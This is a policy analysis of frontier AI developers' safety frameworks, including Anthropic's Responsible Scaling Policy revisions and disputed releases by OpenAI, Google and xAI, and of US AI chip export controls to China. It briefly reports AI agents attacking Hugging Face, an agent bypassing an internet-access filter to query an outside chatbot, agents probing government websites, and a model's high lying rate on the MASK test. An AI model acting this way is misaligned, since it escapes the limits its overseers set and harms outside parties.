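In the summer of 2022, before it had made any public promise to pause, Anthropic finished training its first Claude chatbot and kept it in-house for more safety tests. About three months later, OpenAI launched ChatGPT. TIME's *Inside Anthropic, the AI Company* (2024) reports that the decision to wait probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars, and that the race Amodei had hoped to avoid began anyway. Amodei hoped a public policy would press rivals into similar promises and eventually inspire binding regulation. Much of this happened. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar policies, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes such frameworks as a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union.

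Anthropic called its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy and grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels. More dangerous capabilities called for a higher level.

| Version | What Anthropic changed |
|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Promised to pause if safeguards for the next level were not ready, and to define level 4 by the time it reached level 3 |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Kept the pause, but replaced fixed tests with a general case for safety and allowed six months between full evaluations instead of three |
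| 2.1, March 2025 | Dropped the promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Stopped requiring level 3 security to withstand sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Replaced the general pause with delays that depend on what rivals do |
| 3.1 to 3.4, April to July 2026 | Stated that it remains free to pause, redefined two danger thresholds, and gave its oversight trust a say over outside reviews |

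Anthropic said it made the early changes because, among other reasons, the three-month interval had pushed its teams to test frequently rather than develop better methods. It also disclosed that it had missed that interval by three days.

The change of May 2025 is harder to assess. Anthropic argued that attackers were more likely to get dangerous help through a universal jailbreak than by stealing a model, so it did not need to defend against its own most capable employees. That may be right, but in the same month Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model to need level 3 safeguards. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether it relaxed the standard because it had analysed the threat better or because it could not meet the standard in time. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (2025) pointed out that Anthropic had also released Opus 4 without the detailed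 tests for level 4 that it had promised in 2023. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated".

### What version 3.0 promises

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do to keep catastrophic risk low. Anthropic wrote of the industry-wide measures that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

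The two lists differ most for AI that could dramatically speed up AI research. Anthropic thinks a developer with such a model should have to argue convincingly that no state or insider, including the chief executive, could use or steal it to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to do ambitious security research, keep full logs of its critical development work, systematically check its models' behaviour, and report publicly on all of this.

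Anthropic still promises to delay development and release in two situations:

1. It has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
2. It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

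In the most likely situation, which falls between these two, several developers are close together and at least one is careless or will not show what it is doing. Anthropic has not promised to delay in that case. It also concedes that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in, and both promises take effect only with clear or strong evidence. So when Anthropic doesn't know, it may continue, whereas under the 2023 promise a lack of safeguards was enough to stop it.

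In exchange, Anthropic now shows outsiders more. It publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments", and a report every three to six months on the risks of its models. It sends the risk reports to outside reviewers, who may publish their disagreements but cannot block a model's release.

### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

Anthropic's main argument is that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. It argues that if one pauses while the others continue without strong safeguards, the least careful developers set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, by Gallagher, quotes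 him in an account of work by the Midas Project, a group that tracks when AI companies change or violate their safety policies.

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and argued for the change, gave a second reason for it. A model that crossed a threshold could have forced a ruinous slowdown, which created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". A strict condition can therefore make the assessments it relies on less reliable. Karnofsky doesn't believe Anthropic made unreasonable judgements under this pressure, but the judgements were getting harder. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out took more subjective assessments than the company would like.

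Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, compared these policies to a product that a company releases early and then improves. He argued that research could take decades to mature, so developers should try out rough commitments and revise them often. When version 3.0 came out, he wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones.

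One critic replied to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that if Anthropic had meant its promise to depend on other companies, it could have said so. The critic had read the promise as unconditional and considered making it conditional a massive change. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now considered any developer's safety promises worthless. Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted something like this in July 2024. According to Gallagher, they argued that the investors and computing companies that pay for training runs would not tolerate promises that cut into returns, even at a developer that started out caring about safety.

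Karnofsky is right that nobody should have taken the promise as unbreakable. But Anthropic had written a criterion, adequate safeguards, and did not claim to have met it for future models. It also wrote that the situation it feared, in which a lone pause makes the world less safe, "has not yet arisen". Anthropic's leadership proposed the change and its board approved it. The change eroded the promise, though the argument for it may still be sound. However, any developer in a race can make that argument, including the careless one that the others are worried about. The same is true of OpenAI's point that others had replicated GPT-2.

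### Safeguards that depend on rivals

OpenAI added a competitor clause to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. If a rival releases a model with High or Critical capabilities but without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. If OpenAI can't tell what a rival has done, it must keep its requirements as they are.

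Google DeepMind wrote in its first framework, in May 2024, that it would put work on hold or take other steps if a model neared a dangerous capability before safeguards were ready. In February 2025 it added that its use of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Meta promised that month that if it could not reduce the risk from a model that would "uniquely" enable a catastrophic attack, it would stop developing the model. This promise also depends on rivals, because a model does not "uniquely" enable an attack if attackers can already get the same help elsewhere.

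Developers defend such clauses by pointing to marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to what already exists. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* accepts that measuring marginal risk is generally sensible, but gives several reasons why matching a rival's weaker safeguards could raise the total risk. It is very hard to evaluate a competitor's model from outside, or to be sure that its safeguards are weaker. Some harms also grow with the number of users. Suppose a rival's chatbot gives dangerous health advice to 5 in every million users and has 100 million users, while a careful developer's chatbot does so to 1 in a million and has 300 million. Together they endanger 800 people. If the careful developer relaxes to its rival's standard, they endanger 2,000, even though the rival's chatbot was already on the market.

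Standards can also fall step by step. One developer's weaker standard becomes the baseline for the next, so a single defector could lead many others to follow at once. A slow decline would be harder to notice. Ten successive cuts of 5% would leave about 60% of the original protection, and each developer could truthfully say it had changed very little.

### The Summer 2026 index

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, collected evidence on nine companies from public documents and a survey up to 3 June 2026. The evidence covered 37 indicators in six areas, from risk assessment to whistleblowing. Seven outside experts graded each company in each area from A to F against absolute standards, choosing their own weights, and the institute averaged the grades. Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each.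 xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Anthropic's safety framework also got the highest grade in its area, a B-, although the reviewers wanted the company to restore its pause commitment. They wrote that the four companies' retreats had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

The grades depend heavily on who gave them. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several of the experts share the institute's concerns about advanced AI, and that four of the nine companies did not answer the survey. Mistral objected that the method penalises developers that publish their models' weights and let customers add their own controls. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the experts disagreed.

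The finding on pause commitments is more reliable than the grades because it concerns published texts that anyone can compare. But it is fairly coarse, since "weakened or voided" can describe both Anthropic's rewrite and a much more guarded clause like OpenAI's.

By the time of the index, Anthropic and OpenAI had each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute objected that each would do so only if several companies in several countries stopped together on verifiable terms. None of the three had defined what would start such a pause, what would end it, or who would decide.

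### Three disputed releases

A developer can also leave its text alone and argue about what it means. Gallagher describes three such releases.

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it had classified as High in cyber capability. By the Midas Project's reading of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, this classification required safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. OpenAI acknowledged deep in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the required standard. It explained that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that can also act on their own over long periods. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, another critic, found no ambiguity in the text. Even on OpenAI's reading, nobody can reliably tell when a model needs the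 safeguards, because OpenAI says it has no robust way to evaluate long-range autonomy.

Google's case depends on whether it had a new model. On 12 February 2026 it released an updated "Deep Think" mode for Gemini 3, which scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework commits it to new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The Midas Project asked whether Google had published any. A spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the earlier evaluations applied, and later added that Google had run additional evaluations and found the model safe to launch. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety document. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on this newer model, which would mean that people used an unannounced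 frontier model for seven days. If Google did run the extra evaluations, it may still have kept its promise to evaluate, but outsiders have only Google's statement that it ran them.

xAI had the clearest rule of the three. Its framework of August 2025 barred it from deploying a model that lies more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of whether a model will state things it knows to be false when under pressure to do so. A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%. The company answered that the threshold didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher replies that the danger of losing control is arguably greater with a model that acts on a computer than with one that chats. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%. That may look suspiciously close to the limit, but a developer that works on a model until it passes is also using a threshold as intended.

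xAI released the model despite the rule's precise limit, but that limit kept the dispute short. Because 71.9 is above 50, xAI had to argue about the rule's scope. OpenAI and Google could argue about whether they had broken a rule at all, and no independent body could settle the matter before release.

### A law that enforces what developers write

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The law took effect in January 2026 and carries a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, a small sum for companies with revenues in the billions. The law mostly lets each developer decide how strong its safeguards are. A developer may also rewrite its framework, as long as it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days of a material change.

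Anthropic endorsed SB 53 but, just before the law took effect, published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. According to Gallagher, this framework is much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy and defines tiers of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. Anthropic says it wants to keep the scaling policy focused on its most important measures instead of adding every legal obligation, and that laws define terms like "catastrophic risk" in their own ways. Those are ordinary reasons to keep two documents, but the separation let Anthropic drop its pause promise in February 2026 without changing the framework it had written for SB 53.

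A law like SB 53 gives developers a reason to promise less. Before it, a developer that fell short of a generous framework risked only embarrassment. Under the law, every extra promise in the legal document is a possible violation, so a sensible lawyer would advise leaving it out. Dean Ball, the former Trump adviser who criticised the government's informal licensing of models, defends the law's light touch, arguing that AI is changing too fast for policymakers to write the best standards into law. Gallagher thinks Ball is probably right about policymakers, but says the disputed releases show what happens when companies write the standards themselves.

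### Pauses without a promise

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 followed failures. In July a swarm of its AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of hacking skills. On 18 August OpenAI said it had paused some of its training for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The pause covered reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to prepare its latest models for deployment. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned run of this kind until 28 August.

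On 20 September, 23 days into a training run, an agent bypassed a filter on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), from the Press Trust of India, reports that OpenAI stopped the run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press connected this pause to earlier incidents in which agents probed US government websites. OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra that month.

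OpenAI's September pause was broad, and the company did not wait for its rivals to stop. But the incident that preceded it suggests OpenAI's August repairs were incomplete. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident it had additional safeguards, a condition outsiders cannot check. The rewritten safety rules would be the natural place to set out the conditions for restarting training.

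Anthropic's delay of 30 November had no such trigger. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic acted "proactively", without any safety or security incident. The company used the time to move staff to security work, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that Anthropic was moving more than 100 further employees to safety work, including several of the most senior people who build its models. The pause in general releases, which delayed some launches, was to last until Anthropic's misuse classifiers improved.

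It is hard to say how much the hold cost Anthropic. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, notes that Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, so its current products arrived before the hold. Shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement, though a stock index was adding the company that day, which forces some funds to buy. The post also objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or will see the new one. However, in the prospectus it filed on 26 October, Anthropic had already told investors about a delay of more than a month. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, and even this post concludes that the company did move something.

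The 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new model to improve later ones is also hard for outsiders to check. Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt, and Anthropic decides which work qualifies.

Anthropic took these steps shortly after learning that AI was speeding up the company's research. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had studied Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers attributed much of the speedup to AI, but they disagreed on some points, and Anthropic redacted parts of their report. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought the company had crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D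 Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Constantin reports that Anthropic then said it did meet the threshold.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains what such a doubling means. If computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally triple in a year, their combined effect grows ninefold. At double that rate, a developer gets two years of growth in one, or 81-fold growth (9 × 9). The threshold also requires that AI plausibly caused much of the speed-up and that the trend would probably lead to even faster progress.

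The 2025 versions of the policy required safeguards at a similar threshold, and Anthropic had promised not to train or deploy models without adequate ones. That promise would probably have been tested in the autumn of 2026, about nine months after Anthropic dropped it. The promises in version 3.0 probably did not require a delay. Amodei wrote that American frontier developers are "rarely more than a few months apart", which makes it hard to show that no competitor is close. Anthropic briefly delayed training anyway, partly to protect the next model's weights.

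These events give Karnofsky's argument some support. Anthropic admitted to crossing a serious threshold once doing so no longer risked halting its work. Its models had improved a great deal since February, so the timing is weak evidence of whether the earlier judgement was honest. But it is what one would expect if heavy consequences discourage a company from reporting bad news about itself.

A promise to pause still has an advantage over a pause that a developer decides on at the time, because customers and rivals who believe the promise can plan around it in advance. In Kydland and Prescott's argument, this is why promises are valuable. Anthropic's delay may have made its next model safer, but it gave OpenAI and Google no reason to expect another delay.

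Amodei wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". He proposed a federal law under which companies would assess the risks of each new frontier model when they start to train it or use it internally, and submit to independent testing and audits. Evaluators would work inside the companies with access like that of employees. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Amodei also suggested a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company may use a significantly more powerful model to develop the next one. That is at least four times as long as the wait Anthropic chose for itself.

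Anthropic and OpenAI had already agreed to admit such evaluators without waiting for a law. Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have let evaluators in but have not shown them everything an employee could see, in order to protect their intellectual property.

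## Conditions on AI chips sold to China

Conditions on selling AI chips to China have the force of US law, unlike those that developers write for themselves and can change. People who smuggle chips to China face prosecution. But the administration can change the conditions without a vote in Congress or public comment. It loosened them in steps from May 2025, then tightened some in November 2026 after a scandal at Nvidia, the world's dominant maker of AI chips.

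### From presumed refusal to the H200

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, imposed the first broad controls on 7 October 2022, covering advanced computing chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023). Companies needed a licence to sell China chips above certain technical thresholds, which BIS would refuse by default. The controls barred Nvidia's H100, so Nvidia designed a weaker chip for China, the H800. When the 2023 revision of the controls blocked the H800 too, Nvidia developed the H20. The H100 is roughly three to seven times as fast as the H20 on AI calculations, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China*.

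In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration published the AI diffusion rule, which extended chip licensing worldwide. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), eighteen allies and partners could receive chips without a licence, many other countries could expect approval up to a cap, and the most sensitive countries could expect refusal. The rule also covered the weights of the most advanced closed models.

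Exporters did not have to comply with most of the rule until 15 May 2025, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg noted. That month the Trump administration called the rule "ill-conceived and counterproductive" and said it planned to repeal it and would not enforce it in the meantime, according to NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026). BIS formally rescinded the rule 18 months later and did not replace it before then.

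The administration also eased its limits on chip sales to China itself. In July 2025 it lifted its own ban on selling the H20. The Los Angeles Times' *Why is Nvidia's CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?* (2025) reports that the administration agreed in August to let Nvidia and its American rival AMD sell chips to China in return for 15% of the sales. On 8 December President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, a more powerful chip released in 2024 that American AI companies still use.

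This time the government wanted 25%. US law bars taxes on exports, so the government planned to bring the chips, most of which come from Taiwan, through the United States and charge an import tariff, according to Asianet Newsable's *Elizabeth Warren Demands Nvidia CEO Testify*.

### What the January 2026 rule requires

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) turned Trump's announcement into law on 15 January 2026 with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). To be covered by the rule, a chip must have a total processing performance (TPP), BIS's measure of computing power, under 21,000. Its memory bandwidth, the rate at which it exchanges data with its memory, must be under 6,500 gigabytes per second. The chip must also have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule. The H200 has a TPP of about 16,000, well under the TPP limit.

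For these chips, BIS replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exporters who meet every condition, though it may still refuse them. The change applies only to chips shipped from the United States to users in China or Macau. BIS still presumes denial for chips shipped from anywhere else, or to a Chinese company's data centre in a third country.

| Condition | What the exporter must supply | How someone could check it |
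|---|---|---|
| Cap on volume | Evidence that China and Macau will get no more than 50% of the computing power that US customers have received in the same chip since its launch | Compare the exporter's sales records with customs data |
| Sufficient US supply | Data showing that no US order will wait longer, and that factories will not divert capacity from US customers | Inspect order books and delivery times; diverted capacity is much harder to show |
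| No military users | Confirmation that no military or blacklisted party will receive the chips or use them remotely | Compare names with government lists and visit the sites |
| Customer screening | The buyer's procedures for finding out who its own customers are | Audit the buyer's customer files |
| Remote access | A list of remote users from China, Russia and six other places, and assurances about who will receive models trained on the chips | Examine the data centre's usage logs |
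| Physical security | A description of the buyer's measures | Visit the data centre |
| Testing | A certificate from an independent US laboratory before any export | Have a second laboratory repeat the tests |

The cap is the easiest condition to calculate. If US customers have received 1 million H200s since 2024, up to 500,000 may go to China. Because the count starts at the chip's launch, nearly two years of American sales already counted when the rule took effect, so some sales to China fell within the cap from the first day. The formula also rules out another chip designed only for China, because a chip with no American sales has a cap of zero.

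The supply condition is harder to check. An auditor can see that a customer in Texas waited five months for its chips, but to find out whether sales to China caused the wait, the auditor would have to know what the factory would otherwise have made. The rule also allows for "normal lead times", which may already be long when chips are scarce.

The laboratory picks a representative sample from each batch and confirms that the chips are no more powerful than the exporter declared. It must have its headquarters in the United States and no financial stake in the sale beyond its fee, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can disqualify it at any time. In its announcement of the rule, *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), BIS said the tests would verify "performance and security", but the rule itself requires the laboratory to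 assess only technical capabilities and functions.

The cap, the supply condition and the tests all apply before a chip leaves the country, so BIS can enforce them by withholding permission. The conditions on screening and remote access matter most once the chip is running in China, when BIS depends on the exporter for information and the exporter depends on the buyer. One assurance bars the buyer from passing the weights of models trained on the chips to undisclosed users without BIS's approval, but weights are files, and BIS would not see someone copy them. BIS promises to confirm "relevant elements" of what exporters certify, by any method it thinks appropriate. It can't get the chips back if a company lied, but it can refuse that company later licences.

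The conditions that protect American customers, which set a percentage and forbid any delay, are also more precise than those on security. The security conditions mostly require the exporter to describe the buyer's measures, and they set no minimum standard for locks, guards or screening.

### Approvals and shipments

From December 2025 to May 2026, companies applied to export more than 3.4 million chips to China, and the Commerce Department approved 879,000 of them, about a quarter, according to figures the House Foreign Affairs Committee disclosed in November. Some of the remaining applications may still have been pending. The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* reports that the approvals covered Nvidia and AMD chips, including thousands for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD. All four are on a Pentagon list of companies allegedly backed by the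 Chinese military.

These approvals did not necessarily break the January rule. The rule excludes military users as the export regulations define them, and the Pentagon's list is separate. An official could therefore approve a sale to Alibaba without waiving any condition, which suggests that the exclusion covers fewer companies than the term "military users" implies.

By July, about ten Chinese firms had approval. But Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told the House committee that month that there had been "very few shipments against licenses", the South China Morning Post reported. Beijing was a large part of the reason. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) cites an August filing in which Nvidia told investors that the Chinese government had restricted some H200 sales. In November Nvidia announced that it was no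 longer shipping H200s to China.

People often confuse the number of chips approved for sale with the number shipped. At a Senate hearing on 3 December, Senator Elizabeth Warren said Nvidia had "sold nearly a million advanced chips to China" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Her figure is close to the number approved, which includes AMD's chips, and far above the shipments Kessler described.

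Even if few chips reach China, some can go to the wrong buyer. Reuters reported that a Chinese university with deep ties to the military bought H200s in October 2026 despite being on the US export blacklist. If the report is right, either the screening failed or the chips reached the university outside the licensing system.

The public cannot see which conditions BIS wrote into individual licences. In January, the Commerce Department and the White House did not answer a reporter's question about how the security requirements would work, according to Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026). But the Office of Rep. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee, points out that the law lets the heads of the relevant committees, from either party, demand applications, approvals and licence conditions.

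BIS also has few people to check what exporters certify. Legis1 reports that Kessler called its enforcement unit overburdened in July, when he defended a request for $215 million more in funding. In the January rule, BIS predicted about 100 extra licence applications a year, each with claims about buyers in China that it would need to verify.

### Comments from the buyers

BIS issued the January rule without inviting public comment, as the law allows, but some of the Chinese companies it hoped to constrain may have influenced the conditions. Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, answered questions from four lawmakers behind closed doors on 2 December 2026, and the House committee released a summary. According to the Straits Times' account of the summary, the Commerce Department shared its proposed conditions with Nvidia in early 2026. Nvidia asked Alibaba and ByteDance, and perhaps Tencent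 and Baidu, for their views, and the companies sent back edits. Teter then presented the Chinese companies' position on a call with US agencies. Kessler had sent him the draft and asked him to join the call, according to the summary.

Nobody has established whether the department adopted any of the edits. It is also unclear whether the draft was for the January rule or for the terms of particular licences. The account comes from a committee whose chairman, Republican Brian Mast, opposes the sales, and no transcript was public when the summary came out.

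A regulator has good reason to ask buyers how a condition would work in practice. For example, only a cloud company knows what its usage logs record, and a condition that no buyer can meet amounts to a ban. But the remote-access and screening conditions exist because the government doesn't fully trust these buyers. If the buyers helped write the conditions, outsiders need to see what changed as a result. A public comment period would have put both the companies' requests and their critics' replies on the public record.

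### Megaspeed and the November rule

Chinese companies could also use advanced chips without importing them. From October 2023, BIS barred exports to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" with headquarters in China. BIS did not specify whether this covered renting computing power to a Chinese customer. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The diffusion rule would have limited how many chips such countries could buy, but the administration had set it aside.

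Megaspeed, a Singapore company with data centres in Malaysia, bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. The Commerce Department began investigating it in 2024 on suspicion that some of the chips had gone to China, and the Justice Department later took over a criminal inquiry. Singapore is also investigating the company, which denies wrongdoing.

Accounts differ on when Nvidia cut off Megaspeed. The two departments say Nvidia had put it on a "no sell" list by June 2025. Teter said the decision came in October, and that he may not have told Nvidia's customers in South-East Asia, so some of them may have kept supplying Megaspeed. According to the committee's summary, Kessler gave Teter permission to ask enforcement officials about the open investigation. They told him that sharing such information would be "highly unusual".

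The inquiry became a national scandal in November 2026, when reports revealed that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had had a relationship with Alice Huang, a former head of Megaspeed. US officials suspected her of links to Chinese intelligence. China denies that she is a spy, and the US Attorney General said in November that his department had reached no conclusion. Jensen Huang says he never gave her confidential information. WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026) reports that he resigned on 12 November and that the board reinstated him 11 days later, after Trump lobbied for him.

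Four days after the resignation, BIS filed a rule on remote access, which took effect on 19 November. Exporters now need a licence if they know that chips are going to a data centre anywhere in the world that gives companies from China or other countries under a US arms embargo more than 12 million TPP of computing power. *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) cites a TechCrunch calculation that this equals about 750 H100s or H200s. The diffusion rule would have let a buyer receive more than twice as much without a licence.

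BIS also began requiring licences for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it saw a higher risk of diversion. Recipients headquartered in the US are exempt if their suppliers file monthly reports.

Under the new rule, if a data centre cannot or will not say enough about its customers, the exporter must resolve the problem before shipping, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The rule also applies after delivery. An operator that starts renting installed chips to Chinese companies above the threshold needs a licence, and operators already doing so had 90 days to get one. Systems that only recommend products or content, such as those of online shops, are exempt.

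A court might not uphold all of this. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had long advised companies that providing computing power fell outside the export regulations. BIS had also urged Congress to pass a bill giving it authority over remote access, but the bill has not become law. In June, the Commerce Department had already stretched its power over transfers of technology to cover the use of technology, when it restricted Anthropic's models. BIS now says its 2023 rule covered rented chips all along, which would mean it left the rule unenforced against a large and visible trade for three years.

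The rule also has an unusual origin. It is the strictest change to the controls since Trump took office, but the Bureau of Industry and Security, which is responsible for them, apparently did not write it. According to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale reads this as a sign that the administration was split.

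Nvidia tightened its own checks on 30 November, the day before Huang testified to the House. It will require some overseas cloud providers to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that verifies which chips they hold and where the chips are, so that the Commerce Department can audit them. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking* adds that staff will visit customers after delivery to check that the chips are still there. The tool covers more than 100,000 chips, compared with the 879,000 approved for China in six months. It can detect that a chip has moved from Malaysia to Shanghai, but a location check alone can't show that someone in Shanghai is renting a chip that is still in Malaysia.

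Nvidia also created the post of chief compliance officer. After two days of testimony, Meeks said that nobody had really been in charge of export compliance at the company. Huang had said Teter was in charge, but Teter had denied it, according to Daily Sabah's *Nvidia lawyer says alleged Chinese spy sought job at chipmaker*.

### Why the government relaxed the controls

If speed pressure played a part in the H200 decision, it came from a rival's progress, since no deadline forced the decision. Media reports at the time said Trump acted partly because Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese competitor, claimed gains in the performance of its chips. The Straits Times' *US lawmaker demands details on Trump's decision to sell Nvidia H200 chips* reports that John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, wrote in reply that Huawei had achieved those gains with a chip it obtained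 illegally through shell companies. On his account, the controls were working, and Huawei's next chip would probably be worse because it would have to rely on Chinese factories. America's hurry to build AI seems to have made the January rule stricter, since the supply condition and the cap put American customers first.

Export revenue was a stronger incentive, at least for Nvidia. Huang has put the Chinese AI market at $50 billion. The US government also stood to gain, through its 25% fee on each sale. But it needed Beijing's cooperation to raise that money, and it can't have collected much because so few chips had shipped by July.

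Diplomacy is the best-documented motive, though the evidence concerns other controls. In September 2025 BIS extended its blacklist to companies at least half owned by blacklisted ones. Six weeks later, after trade talks with China, it suspended the change for a year (Swanson 2025, *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year*). By July 2026 the Commerce Department had not added a Chinese company to its control list since October, the longest gap in more than a decade. Shepardson and Freifeld report that Meeks accused Trump of turning export controls into "a bargaining chip". These facts show that the administration was willing to bargain with export controls, but not that it did so with those on the H200.

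Nvidia lobbied the government, and Huang met Trump and Republican senators on 3 December 2025, five days before the announcement. He told reporters that Nvidia could not go on selling China degraded chips because Chinese buyers "won't accept that". Nvidia also reportedly gave $25 million towards Trump's White House ballroom. According to Mast, Huang testified that the White House had asked for the donation. Warren alleges that Huang's lobbying also blocked restrictions on chip sales in the previous year's defence bill. None of this proves that Huang or Nvidia bought the decision. Huang had made the same argument for years, and several of Trump's advisers agreed with it, so it is hard to separate the effect of the lobbying from that of the argument itself.

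The administration bases its public defence on that argument. Kessler said in the Bureau of Industry and Security's January statement that export controls "should evolve with changes in technology" and that controlled sales would strengthen American technology. Officials added that the chips were generations behind the best. Huang argues that a ban gives Chinese chipmakers a protected home market, whereas sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American products. He accepts that national security requires some limits. On Megaspeed, he told the Senate he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them. According to Meeks, however, Huang conceded in the House that some American chips had been diverted, which he had previously denied.

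In January 2026, Amodei responded to the argument about dependence by writing that China will build its own chip industry whatever America sells it, and that sales only give it "a big boost" during the years this takes. The same month, Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, told Congress that the H200 would "supercharge" China's military modernisation, according to The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026).

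China has since restricted purchases of the chip, even though its companies want it. This supports Amodei's view that China does not intend to become dependent on it. But the restrictions also meant that, at least by July, the sales had given China little of the boost he feared.

Diplomacy and sincere belief in Huang's argument, which lobbying helped spread, probably explain more of the relaxation than speed or the fee. The tightening had a different cause. Remote access had been a known gap since 2023, and the administration acted on it within days after its most prominent opponent of controls lost his job.

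### Was the relaxation warranted?

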